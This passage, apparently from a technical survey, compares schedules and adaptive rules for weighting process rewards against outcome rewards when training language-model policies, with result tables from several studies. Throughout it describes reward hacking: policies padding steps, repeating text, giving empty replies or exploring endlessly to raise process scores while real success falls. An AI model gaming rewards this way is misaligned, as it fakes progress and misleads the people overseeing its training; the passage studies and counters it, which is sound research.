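| Run | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
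|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed λ | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Decayed λ | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

The policy trained with a fixed process-reward weight did worse than the one trained on the outcome reward alone on everything except Fine Cut. Its Content Selection score ended below its starting level and barely above 0.478, the score for selecting every shot. Decaying the weight gave the best overall score, and most of the gain over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut.

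The policy's behaviour explains much of the difference. A rollout counts as truncated if it reaches the 100-turn limit or another budget before the model finishes.

| Run | Turns | Tool calls | Images viewed | Truncated rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed λ | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Decayed λ | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

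The model learned from the process reward to look at the footage before editing it. With a fixed weight on that reward, the model kept looking and often failed to deliver an edit. After update 30, its process reward continued to rise while its outcome reward fell. Over the last ten updates, the outcome reward in training averaged 0.257 with the fixed weight, 0.356 with the outcome reward alone and 0.394 with the decayed weight.

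The judge's instructions already ruled out credit for routine checks. They also penalized repetition, but only when the model ran an identical command three turns in a row with the same result. The normalization may have added to the problem, because it compares each turn's process score with scores from other rollouts at the same turn number. At turn 60, for example, the comparison includes only rollouts still running, so the process reward never favours finishing over carrying on.

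Fine Cut may have gained most because its rollouts mix good and bad turns. The outcome reward gives every turn in a rollout equal credit, which makes it a poor guide in these cases. Before training, the process judge rated 17% of Fine Cut turns as positive and 36% as negative. On the other tasks, it rated 43% to 55% as positive and 9% to 12% as negative.

### How much the trailer experiment proves

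Zhao and colleagues chose the decay window after seeing the fixed run's curves, and they started the decayed run from that run's checkpoint at update 20. Their experiment therefore did not test whether the right time to start the decay can be chosen without an earlier run. A designer who has no such run to look at might start the decay too late, or so early that the policy learns little from the process reward.

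The fixed and decayed runs shared a checkpoint and their first 20 updates, so the gap between them arose afterwards. But each method had only one training run, and all the runs used the same random seed. Repeating each test four times reduces the noise in the scores but does not show how much another training run would differ.

The decayed run also used less process reward overall, with an average λ of 0.22 over the 50 updates, compared with 0.5 in the fixed run. Without a run at a constant 0.22, we cannot tell whether the decayed run did better because the process reward came early or because there was less of it. The test of the deferred confidence reward had the same problem. Timing is a plausible explanation because outcome reward fell sharply late in the fixed run, but a weaker constant process reward might also have prevented that fall.

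The Fine Cut result is also weakened by the fact that both judges are Gemini models, which may give high scores to the same features of an edit. On the two tasks scored by formula, the decayed run was 0.052 better than outcome-only training on one and 0.017 worse on the other.

This also wasn't a strict cold start. Most of the tasks give partial credit, and the untrained model already averaged 0.284, so the outcome reward could often rank rollouts from the first update.

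### Both directions on grade-school mathematics

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tried both a phase-in and a phase-out with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K problems. The "hard" reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The "continuous" reward combined closeness to the right number, the model's confidence in its text, signs of reasoning such as length and mathematical symbols, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Both schedules moved linearly from one reward to the other between steps 50 and 150 of a 200-step run.

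| Reward | Accuracy on 100 test problems |
|---|---|
| Hard throughout | 40% |
| Continuous, then hard (phase-out) | 33% |
| Hard, then continuous (phase-in) | 33% |
| Continuous throughout | 28% |

The tie is weak evidence about which direction is better. With 100 problems, the difference between two accuracies near 33% has a standard error of almost 7 points, not counting variation between training runs. Sahoo used one seed, and each step trained on only four rollouts of one problem. Even the 12-point gap between the hard and continuous rewards is less than two standard errors.

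Accuracy with the hard reward also stopped rising within the first 50 steps, before either schedule had changed any weight. The policy was evidently solving enough problems to learn from the outcome reward from the start, so a phase-out could add little. But the continuous run does show a familiar problem, in which the policy quickly maximized the easy parts of the reward, such as confidence in its own text, while correctness hardly improved.

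### Signs of over-optimization

A phase-out works best if it begins before the policy starts to exploit the process reward. If it begins too late, the designer needs to notice quickly. The table lists the main signs of a late start, with a first response to each.

| Sign | First response |
|---|---|
| Process reward rises while outcome reward falls | Return to a checkpoint from before the fall and start lowering λ |
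| Rollouts get longer with no gain in outcome | Stop summing step scores; use their average or minimum |
| More rollouts reach the length or turn limit | Pause training and check whether unfinished or repetitive rollouts are earning reward |
| Rollouts shrink to a few words | Restore the outcome reward and give no process reward to a response without an answer |
| Entropy or divergence from the starting model jumps | Pause, test accuracy on held-out problems, and lower the learning rate or strengthen the KL penalty |

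The most direct sign that the model is exploiting the process reward is a gap between that reward and the outcome reward. This gap appeared in the trailer experiment and again in *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained a shopping agent on a learned dense reward alone. The agent's success rate rose and then fell while its dense reward kept climbing.

Random variation can hide a small fall in the outcome reward. With 512 rollouts per update and a 30% success rate, the difference between two ten-update averages has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and somewhat more because rollouts of the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A fall of 3 points is worth acting on, but a fall of half a point isn't. Both averages should use the same problems, since a harder batch also lowers the outcome reward.

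Length is harder to interpret, because longer rollouts can be an improvement. The decayed run in the trailer experiment used more turns than outcome-only training and scored higher. Truncation is less ambiguous, and it can be the only warning before a sudden collapse. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PRM rewards on every problem, at double their usual weight, and outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems. Until step 360, none of the responses that the answer checker accepted were highly repetitive or cut off by the length limit. The first such responses appeared at step 361, and rewards and accuracy had collapsed by step 365.

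A ten-update average would miss a collapse that takes five steps. The program should track truncation and repetition separately among successful rollouts, and stop automatically when either appears in more than an isolated case. Incorrect responses in this run had long been more repetitive than correct ones without causing a collapse, so an average over all rollouts would have been a less reliable warning. Cheng and colleagues also tried giving repetitive successes no reward, but this helped little because the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

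Entropy measures how random the policy's token choices are, and it can rise or fall when training goes wrong. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 models on random rewards. With 10,000 varied prompts, entropy jumped at about step 400, just as scores on three benchmarks collapsed. With 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly while GSM8K accuracy dropped from 86% to about 32%, so steady entropy doesn't prove that a run is healthy.

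Divergence from the starting model can reveal harm that length does not, as it did in Singh and colleagues' runs at a high process weight. Zhao and colleagues found that large gradients accompanied harm in a separate experiment that used no reward. They trained the trailer model to imitate a copy of itself that received hints at every turn. The trained model's gradients exceeded the clipping limit on 22 of 50 updates, and its overall score fell to 0.044. When the copy received reference answers instead, the gradients never exceeded the limit and the score stayed near its starting level.

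Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, also examine the direction of the updates. This direction changed much more in runs where the model exploited a shortcut than in clean runs. Confining the gradients to directions from a clean run delayed the exploitation, but a designer needs a clean run to use as a reference.

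Another response is to repair the reward during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model periodically read training rollouts and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. In counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training before quality declined. These tasks have no verifiable outcome reward to shift to, so repair matters more there than in mathematics.

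### Taking the worst step instead of the sum

Some collapses come from how the program adds up the step scores, and a change of λ may not prevent them. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues propose a "min-form" instead, in which the worst step determines the credit. If r₁, …, r_n are the step scores and w is the worst step, the return for step t is

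min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

Suppose a four-step solution goes wrong at step 3.

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Min-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sum gives even the wrong step a positive return before the baseline is subtracted. Adding another plausible step worth 0.5 would raise the first return to 2.0, so the policy can raise its return by padding. The extra step would not change the returns under the min-form.

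The change takes little code. The program replaces each score with

r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

and then sums as usual. At a small temperature T (the experiments used 0.1), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score.

With the sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math models collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. In one example, the sum made opening remarks about how to approach a problem more likely and the flawed solution steps less likely, which trains a policy to plan without solving anything. Runs with the min-form stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

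The min-form delayed exploitation but did not end it. With the process reward alone, the policy began giving empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you," at step 270. Extra steps can lower the minimum but not raise it, so a response with almost no content is safe. The PRM's score for a step also doesn't depend on whether anything follows it. Adding the outcome reward on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

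| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the min-form | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 |
| Outcome reward on all problems | 48.3 |
| Process reward only | 49.3 |
| Process reward, plus outcome reward on 10% of problems | 53.3 |

These averages come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the process-only figure leaves out the later failure. Most of the mixture's 5-point lead over the outcome reward comes from one benchmark, AMC, where the mixture scored 82.5% and the outcome reward scored 60.0%. On two other base models, the mixture led by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

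The runs also support using the process reward early. Both min-form versions with a PRM reached the outcome-only run's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many steps. A designer could use the min-form early and then lower λ, but Cheng and colleagues kept their weights constant, so they did not test this.

### Collapse when only the process reward remains

Ordinary advantages can also lead to short, empty responses. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on a PRM's scores alone, and its responses got shorter until they were meaningless strings.

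The paper hypothesizes that, over many updates, the policy learns to stop early because bad scores come before good ones. Suppose the first 40 tokens of a response have an average advantage of −0.1, and a later token has an advantage of +1. The negative advantages add up to −4, so the update makes the whole opening less likely, and the policy seldom reaches the good token again. The derivation assumes that the gradients of different tokens are roughly perpendicular.

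PRPO's remedy is to shift every token's process advantage by the rollout's outcome advantage:

A_t = (PRM score − 0.5)/0.289 + (outcome reward − group average).

The numbers 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the range of the PRM's scores. In a correct rollout, the second term raises every token, which protects necessary steps that the PRM rates poorly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, PRPO reached 64.4% on the MATH test problems and GRPO reached 61.2%.

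This protection is weakest at a cold start. When every rollout in a group fails, the outcome term is zero (apart from a penalty for long responses), so the update again depends on the process reward alone. A phase-out that begins with mostly failed groups therefore needs its own check on response length from the first update.

The fixed mean and standard deviation also matter. When Ding, Lv and colleagues calculated them from each set of rollouts instead, accuracy rose at first, then fell suddenly to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. They suspect that once the policy had become fairly accurate, adequate steps with slightly lower scores got very negative advantages. The best checkpoint before the fall still scored 64.0%, so a table of only the best results would not show the collapse.

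### Using the process reward only to explore

A designer can also keep the process reward out of the final policy's updates altogether. Liu, Guo and colleagues do this by training a temporary copy of the policy. Each cycle has four stages:

1. The copy trains on the dense reward for three steps.
2. It attempts tasks, and the program stores its rollouts with their outcome rewards in place of the dense ones.
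3. The main policy trains for three steps on the outcome reward, with one-eighth of each batch drawn from the stored rollouts that scored highest.
4. A new copy of the updated policy starts the next cycle.

A mistake in the dense reward can then waste exploration, but it can't directly reward the main policy for a failure. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, success rose from 65.1% to 70.6% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 69.0% to 74.7% on ALFWorld. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of up to 7 points.

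A control run suggests that the dense reward contributed. When the temporary copy trained on the outcome reward instead, success on WebShop was 64.1%, about the same as with ordinary GRPO. However, the comparison includes only the main policy's updates, not the extra compute used to train the copies and collect their rollouts.

This approach still depends on some early successes. When the program drew stored rollouts at random instead of choosing the best, most of those drawn early in training were failures, and the final success rate on WebShop was 12.8%. If the temporary copy never succeeds either, relabelling its rollouts gives the main policy nothing to learn from.

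### Which direction to choose

The choice depends mainly on how often the policy succeeds at the start and whether the process reward will improve during training.

| Condition | Favours phase-out | Favours phase-in |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the start | Rare, but not impossible | Common enough to produce many mixed groups |
| Ranking of failed rollouts | Reliable from the first update | Unreliable until the PRM has more data |
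| Source of the process reward | Frozen PRM, fixed rule or judge | PRM that learns from the policy's rollouts |
| Effect on exploration | Leads the policy to useful states it rarely reaches | Discourages useful detours |

Park and colleagues' sparse-to-dense results fit the last row under phase-in. The AIME experiment fits the first two rows under phase-out, because success was rare and the milestones could rank failures accurately.

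The conditions can conflict. If success is rare and the process reward ranks failures badly, neither schedule is safe, and training should start with fine-tuning or easier problems. If a PRM improves at first but the policy later learns to exploit it, the weight can rise and then fall, as in the best of the four schedules for ICPO's confidence bonus. Phasing out the process reward is less necessary if it provably keeps the same best policy as the outcome reward, as Tsao and colleagues' does on predictable tasks.

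Phasing out the process reward also removes it from problems the policy still can't solve. Suppose the policy solves half its problems nearly every time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 50%, but with λ at zero, hardly any group produces an update. The designer should therefore check the share of mixed groups as well as the average success rate before lowering λ, or lower it only for problems the policy has begun to solve.

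The timing is harder to settle in advance. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) discusses the same difficulty with teacher models, which can help a weak policy but hold it back if they stay for the whole run, and describes adaptive withdrawal as an open problem. Without an earlier run as a guide, a designer can branch from a saved checkpoint, as in the trailer experiment. Both branches use the same problems and compute, but one keeps λ fixed and the other lowers it. If the lower-λ branch does at least as well on held-out outcomes, the phase-out can begin at that checkpoint. Otherwise, the designer continues the original run and repeats the comparison at a later checkpoint.

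## Setting the weight from measured reliability

A fixed schedule works only if the designer correctly guesses when the process reward will become reliable or start to mislead. An adaptive rule sets the weight from a measurement taken during training. Ideally, it would measure the error of the process reward, but estimating that takes many successful rollouts. Published methods therefore use something easier to measure, such as the PRM's confidence in a score or how often the policy has visited a state. Most of these measurements are of little use before the first success, when the choice of λ matters most.

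### Confidence in each score

A standard PRM returns one number per step. A score of 0.6 could mean that similar steps led to success about 60% of the time, or that the training data contained too few similar steps to tell. BetaPRM, the model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, returns two numbers. The mean μ estimates the chance of success, and the concentration κ is higher when that estimate is more certain. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, with standard deviation

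σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

With μ = 0.6, σ is 0.28 at κ = 2 and 0.07 at κ = 50.

BetaPRM learns both numbers from counts. For each partial solution, the training data record how many of 16 sampled continuations reached the right answer. An ordinary PRM learns to match the fraction, so it treats 5 out of 16 as if the true chance of success were exactly 31%. BetaPRM instead learns a distribution over that chance that makes the observed count likely. A narrow distribution around 0.8 gets a large loss because it makes 5 successes out of 16 very unlikely, while a wide distribution gets a smaller loss.

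The experiments used BetaPRM only at inference, to choose among 16 finished solutions to mathematics problems with images. The selection rule took each solution's average μ and subtracted a penalty for the share of steps with a high σ. Across four base models for the PRM, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard PRM. A reinforcement learning program could shrink a step's bonus as σ rises, but the experiments did not test this.

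At a cold start, σ could make the scores look more reliable than they are. If nearly all continuations fail, the PRM learns means near zero, and σ is small whenever μ is. At μ = 0.01 and κ = 9, σ is only 0.03, less than half its value in the confident case above. But that is three times the mean, so the PRM can hardly distinguish a step with a 1% chance of success from one with a 4% chance. Dividing σ by μ would show how large the uncertainty is relative to the score.

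The concentration also describes only the policy that generated the continuations. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error for a new policy into two parts:

(PRM score − old policy's success rate) + (old policy's success rate − new policy's success rate).

BetaPRM estimates uncertainty only about the gap between a step's score and the old policy's success rate from that step. Suppose a step scores 0.80, and the old policy succeeds from it 78% of the time but the new policy only 10%. The score is off by 0.70 for the new policy, and κ describes only 0.02 of that error. Qiao and colleagues compared a PRM's scores with the actual success rates of a weak 2-billion-parameter model and found that the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems.

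Their own method averages several PRMs and shifts the weights towards those that give lower scores. If two equally reliable PRMs give 0.8 and 0.4, a moderate shift lowers the average from 0.60 to 0.45. The result can't fall below the lowest score, so it is still too high if every PRM greatly overestimates the policy. Like BetaPRM, this method is designed for inference.

### Evidence from repeated states

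Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated-BEPO*, give a step its own credit only where the rollouts allow a comparison. They train agents on WebShop and ALFWorld, where several rollouts of one task often reach the same page or room. The program merges identical observations from a group of eight rollouts and estimates the value of each state from what followed it:

V(s) = the average of r + γV(s′) over all recorded moves from s to a next state s′.

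A move then earns r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is how much better it was than the average move from the same state. Suppose four rollouts reach the same page of search results. Two open product A, and one of them succeeds. The other two open product B, and both fail. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, A's page is worth 0.5, B's page is worth 0 and the results page is worth 0.25. Opening A therefore earns +0.25 and opening B earns −0.25. The program also gives each move part of the credit from later moves.

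The final advantage of a move is

A = ηA_out + w × g × A_step.

The gate g is 1 if the rollouts visited the state at least twice and moved from it to at least two different states. Otherwise g is 0, and the move gets only the outcome advantage. The step weight w is 1.5, and the outcome weight η falls from 1 to 0.5 when g is 1. Yan and colleagues added these parts one at a time with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop.

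| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Outcome advantage only | 62.5% |
| Step credit at every state | 66.4% |
| Step credit only where the gate is open | 73.8% |
| Same, with the outcome weight halved there | 75.9% |

The gain from the gate is large, but these runs used a single training seed. Success rates were 73.7%, 71.0% and 75.9% when V was computed with one, three and twenty passes, so differences of a few points may be noise. Over three seeds, the full method reached 74.0% and ordinary GRPO 56.8%, though that gap includes the benefit of step credit as well as the gate. The gate also raised the WebShop success rate of GAGPO, a method that computes step credit differently, from 64.5% to 70.1%.

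On both tasks, a failed rollout earns nothing. If all eight rollouts fail, every state value and every step credit is zero, even where the gate is open. Two different next states make a comparison possible but don't guarantee that either led to a success. The same gate might be more useful at a cold start with a process reward that can rank failures.

### Progress of the policy

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ChipSeek*, lower the weight on each process reward as the policy learns to earn it. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Three process rewards, each worth 0 or 1, check whether a response follows the required format, whether its code compiles, and whether software can turn the design into a circuit. The weight on process reward k at update s is

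λ_k(s) = βλ_k(s − 1) + (1 − β)(1 − m_k(s)),

where m_k(s) is the share of rollouts in the batch that earned the reward, and β, between 0 and 1, controls the smoothing. If 20% of the designs compile, the weight on compiling moves towards 0.8. Once 95% compile, it moves towards 0.05.

This rule can work before the first success. Chen and colleagues normalize the rewards separately, so the weights keep their effect even when every design fails its functional tests. The policy can then learn to write designs that compile, as long as some rollouts in a group compile and others don't. The circuit reward can't help yet, because the program attempts the conversion only after a design passes its tests.

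The rule measures how often the policy earns the process reward, not how accurate that reward is. If the policy finds a shortcut that earns the reward every time, the reward's weight falls towards zero, so the rule limits some kinds of exploitation. But a faulty check that the policy can't satisfy keeps its full weight throughout the run. This hardly matters when the check is whether the output compiles, because software can test that exactly. With a PRM, a low average score could mean that the work is poor or that the PRM misjudges good work, and the weight would be high either way.

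Relative to a reference design, the full method's circuits scored 0.84 for delay, 0.87 for area and 0.86 for power, compared with 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91 for GRPO (lower is better). The experiments do not isolate the effect of the changing weights, because the full method also included separate normalization and weights that followed the priorities in each prompt. All the models had first trained on about 29,000 examples, so this wasn't a strict cold start.

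Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use a multiplier instead of a bonus. Their method, EFCA, changes the return of each step to

R̃ = R × clip(1 + λC),

where the clip keeps the multiplier between fixed limits. C is positive if the reply from the environment indicates progress, such as "You open", and negative for a reply such as "Nothing happens". It falls further after several unproductive actions in a row. With the coefficients that did best in their tests, a productive action multiplies the return by 1.6 and an unproductive one by 0.4.

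The average multiplier was mostly at or below 1 early in training and later settled at about 1.4 to 1.5. It rose because the policy took more actions that drew a positive reply, not because the formula depends on the training step. EFCA multiplies the reward, so it has no effect on a rollout that earns zero. This means it can't reward a useful action in a failed attempt, and it does nothing before the first success.

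On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 95.3% with EFCA and 92.0% with HGPO, the method EFCA builds on. Removing either the immediate reply or the recent history from EFCA lowered the score to about 91%, slightly below HGPO, so neither signal helped without the other. The same comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model is doubtful because the paper lists identical HGPO results for both model sizes on every kind of task.

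### Trust in the outcome label

Some tasks have an unreliable outcome reward. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptEvo*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to moderate social media posts, a task on which human reviewers often disagree. The reward is

R = 0.9C × R_out + (1 − 0.9C) × R_proc − P,

where C is the confidence in the reference label, from 0 to 1, and P is a small penalty for misusing tools. A language-model judge supplies R_proc by scoring how well the policy gathered evidence and applied the rules.

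C is the product of two numbers. The first measures agreement among four human annotations and is 1 if all four match, 0.59 if they split three to one and 0.5 if they split evenly. The second comes from a language model that checks whether the rules and evidence support the label, and is 1 if they do, 0.6 if the support is ambiguous and 0.2 if there is none. The outcome reward gets a weight of 0.9 when the label is unanimous and well supported, 0.32 when the annotations split three to one and the support is ambiguous, and 0.18 when the label is unanimous but unsupported.

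Wan and colleagues compared this rule with three fixed mixtures after 60 updates. They tested each policy on posts from the training period and on later posts under changed rules. Each cell gives accuracy on the exact label, then accuracy on the simpler choice between passing a post and finding a violation.

| Outcome weight | Same period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (outcome only) | 54.4%, 68.5% | 51.9%, 65.2% |
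| 0.8 | 54.3%, 67.6% | 53.6%, 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.2%, 67.9% | 54.0%, 66.2% |
| 0.2 | 55.6%, 67.3% | 54.8%, 65.8% |
| 0.9C | 55.4%, 68.1% | 55.2%, 67.3% |

The paper's counts of agreement and support imply that 0.9C averages about 0.68 over the training cases. The runs with fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.8, on either side of that average, both did at least a point worse on the later posts, so the gain there is unlikely to come from the average weight alone. But each mixture was trained only once, and Wan and colleagues caution that single runs do not establish stability or statistical significance.

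The confidence in a label stays the same throughout training, so the weight varies between cases but not with the policy's progress. With an exact answer checker, C would be 1 everywhere and the process weight would be a constant 0.1. C also has no effect when every rollout in a group gets the same outcome reward and no penalty, because the method adds the rewards before normalizing them. At a cold start, the judge's scores would therefore determine most updates, even for the most trusted labels.

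C also does not measure whether the judge is reliable enough to receive the weight taken from the label. In two diagnostic runs, the process reward rose to nearly 0.98 while the outcome reward fell, from 0.569 to 0.455 in one run and from 0.615 to 0.464 in the other. One of the runs used a simplified scoring guide.

### Filtering out conflicting rollouts

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) introduces PROF, which generates more rollouts than it needs and uses the PRM to decide which to train on, so there is no mixing coefficient to choose. PROF keeps correct rollouts with high average process scores and incorrect rollouts with low ones, while balancing the numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts.

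In the pencil problem, rollout A reaches the correct answer through good steps, and rollout D reaches it only because two errors cancel. Rollout B goes wrong at its last step, and rollout C goes wrong from the start. If the filter keeps one correct and one incorrect rollout, it keeps A and C. The update then no longer reinforces D's bad arithmetic or penalizes B's two good steps.

Ye and colleagues compared their filter, PROF, with a blend that adds the average PRM score to the outcome reward. Starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, two versions of PROF reached average accuracies of 40.2% and 39.6%, compared with 37.2% for ordinary GRPO and 35.3% for the blend. Under the blend, responses kept getting longer as the policy learned to add repetitive steps that raised its average process score. PROF also gained more than GRPO for the same total compute, counting generation, training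 and PRM scoring.

Filtering limits the damage from a bad PRM because the outcome reward still determines whether an update makes a rollout more or less likely. A PRM that scores flawed solutions higher can make PROF discard good data, but it can't cause a failed rollout to be rewarded as a success. For the same reason, PROF can't learn from a group in which every rollout fails.

### Improving the process reward during training

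Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, keep the PRM accurate by training it on the policy's own rollouts. Their method, PRIME, needs no step labels. It starts with two extra copies of the policy. One copy stays frozen as a reference, and the other becomes the PRM. Token y_t earns

r(y_t) = β log[π_PRM(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text)],

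where π_PRM and π_ref are the probabilities that the two copies assign to the token. Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a token that the PRM makes twice as probable as the reference does earns about 0.035.

The score for the whole response is the sum of these rewards. The PRM is trained only on outcome labels, to make this score high for correct responses and low for incorrect ones. Because the score is a sum over tokens, training on whole responses also produces a reward for each token. Cui and colleagues call this model an implicit PRM.

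At initialization, the PRM and the reference are identical, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and every token gets a process reward of zero. PRIME scores each batch before updating the PRM on it, so the policy's first update depends only on the outcome reward. The process reward then grows as the PRM moves away from the reference, so it phases in without a schedule. However, this growth reflects how much the PRM has changed, not how accurate it has become.

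The gradual start also depends on the normalization. The main version of PRIME calculates the two advantages separately and subtracts a baseline from each without dividing by the standard deviation, so small process rewards have small effects. Cui and colleagues also give a GRPO version that does divide, which could turn tiny reward differences into large advantages after the PRM's first update.

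To test whether the updates matter, Cui and colleagues took a PRM already trained on 500,000 responses from other models and compared a frozen copy with one that kept learning. The frozen PRM started out accurate but became less accurate during training, while PRMs that kept learning became more accurate. The policy trained with the updated copy also did better than the one trained with the frozen copy.

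A PRM with no prior training, which began as a copy of the policy and learned only from the policy's rollouts, performed best. Cui and colleagues suggest that it was less affected by distribution shift because all its training data came from the current policy.

The table compares PRIME with outcome-only training, using average accuracy on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks.

| Training | Updates | Average accuracy |
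|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 28.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 240 | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 80 | 36.8% |
| PRIME | 160 | 36.5% |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9% |

PRIME matched the outcome-only result in a third as many updates, then made no progress for the next 80 updates. By update 240 it was 4.1 points ahead.

The policy in these experiments had already trained on 230,000 demonstrations and solved 66% of MATH-500 problems, so this was not a cold start. PRIME also keeps only prompts of medium difficulty, so groups with no successes train neither the policy nor the PRM. If every group fails, the process reward stays at zero. Without this filter, the PRM would then learn to give low scores to everything the policy had tried, because it would have no successful responses for comparison.

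### Learning the weight itself

An earlier and more general approach treats the weight as another quantity to learn. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, set this up as bilevel optimization, in which one optimization problem contains another. The inner problem trains the policy on

r + z(s, a) × f(s, a),

where r is the original reward, f is the shaping reward and z is a learned weight for action a in state s. The outer problem adjusts z so that the policy trained in this way earns more of the original reward. A weight can fall to zero or become negative if the shaping reward is harmful. On a pole-balancing task and simulated robots, Hu and colleagues' methods made use of helpful shaping rewards and learned to ignore harmful ones or turn them to advantage.

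The simplest version, with one weight λ and one policy update, shows what the outer problem measures. If g_out and g_proc are the gradients from the two rewards and η is the step size, the updated policy has parameters

θ′ = θ + η(g_out + λg_proc).

If J is the policy's expected accuracy, its rate of change with λ is

dJ/dλ = η × ∇J(θ′) · g_proc.

The weight should rise if the process gradient points in a direction that increases accuracy, and fall if it points the other way. This is close to repeating Singh and colleagues' alignment test throughout training, and it has the same weakness at a cold start. If the updated policy never succeeds, the estimate of ∇J is zero and λ stays at the value the designer set. A single-update test also does not detect the benefit of a process reward that helps only after many updates.

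### A worked rule based on ranking

The following rule is an illustration, not a published method. It uses the ranking measure suggested earlier as a trigger for a phase-in:

λ_t = λ_max × max(0, 2·AUC_t − 1).

AUC_t is the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, with ties counting as half. A useless process reward has an AUC of 0.5 and gets no weight, while a perfect one has an AUC of 1 and gets λ_max. With λ_max = 0.3, an AUC of 0.6 gives λ = 0.06 and an AUC of 0.9 gives λ = 0.24. If the policy starts to exploit the process reward, failures earn higher scores, so the AUC and λ both fall.

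With n₊ successes and n₋ failures, the program estimates the AUC from n₊ × n₋ pairs. If there are no successes, the estimate is 0/0 and the rule gives no value for λ. Defaulting to zero would leave a failing policy with no reward to learn from, so it might never succeed, while defaulting to λ_max would give the process reward its maximum weight before its reliability has been measured.

A single success is hardly better. Suppose seven failures have process scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. If the one success scores 0.70, it ranks above six of them, which gives an AUC of 0.86 and λ = 0.21. If it scores 0.45, it ranks above four, and λ is only 0.04.

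The table shows how much weight the rule would give a useless process reward by chance, assuming a policy with a 1% success rate and independent rollouts.

| Successes | Rollouts needed, on average | Standard error of the AUC | Average λ, as a share of λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 5 | 500 | 0.13 | 10% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 2% |

With 512 rollouts per update, collecting 20 successes takes about four updates at a 1% success rate and 39 at 0.1%. Combining data from many updates reduces the noise, but the older rollouts come from a policy that has since changed. The program should compare only rollouts of the same problem, as in the test on failed rollouts.

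A process reward that only detects the correct final answer would have an AUC of 1 but could not rank two failures. The designer can handle this with the earlier test on failed rollouts. Until the policy has produced about 20 successes, the program can replace 2·AUC − 1 with Kendall's tau between process scores and completed subgoals, because the two measures have the same form. This requires an independent way to count subgoals, and λ must still have an effect in groups of failures.
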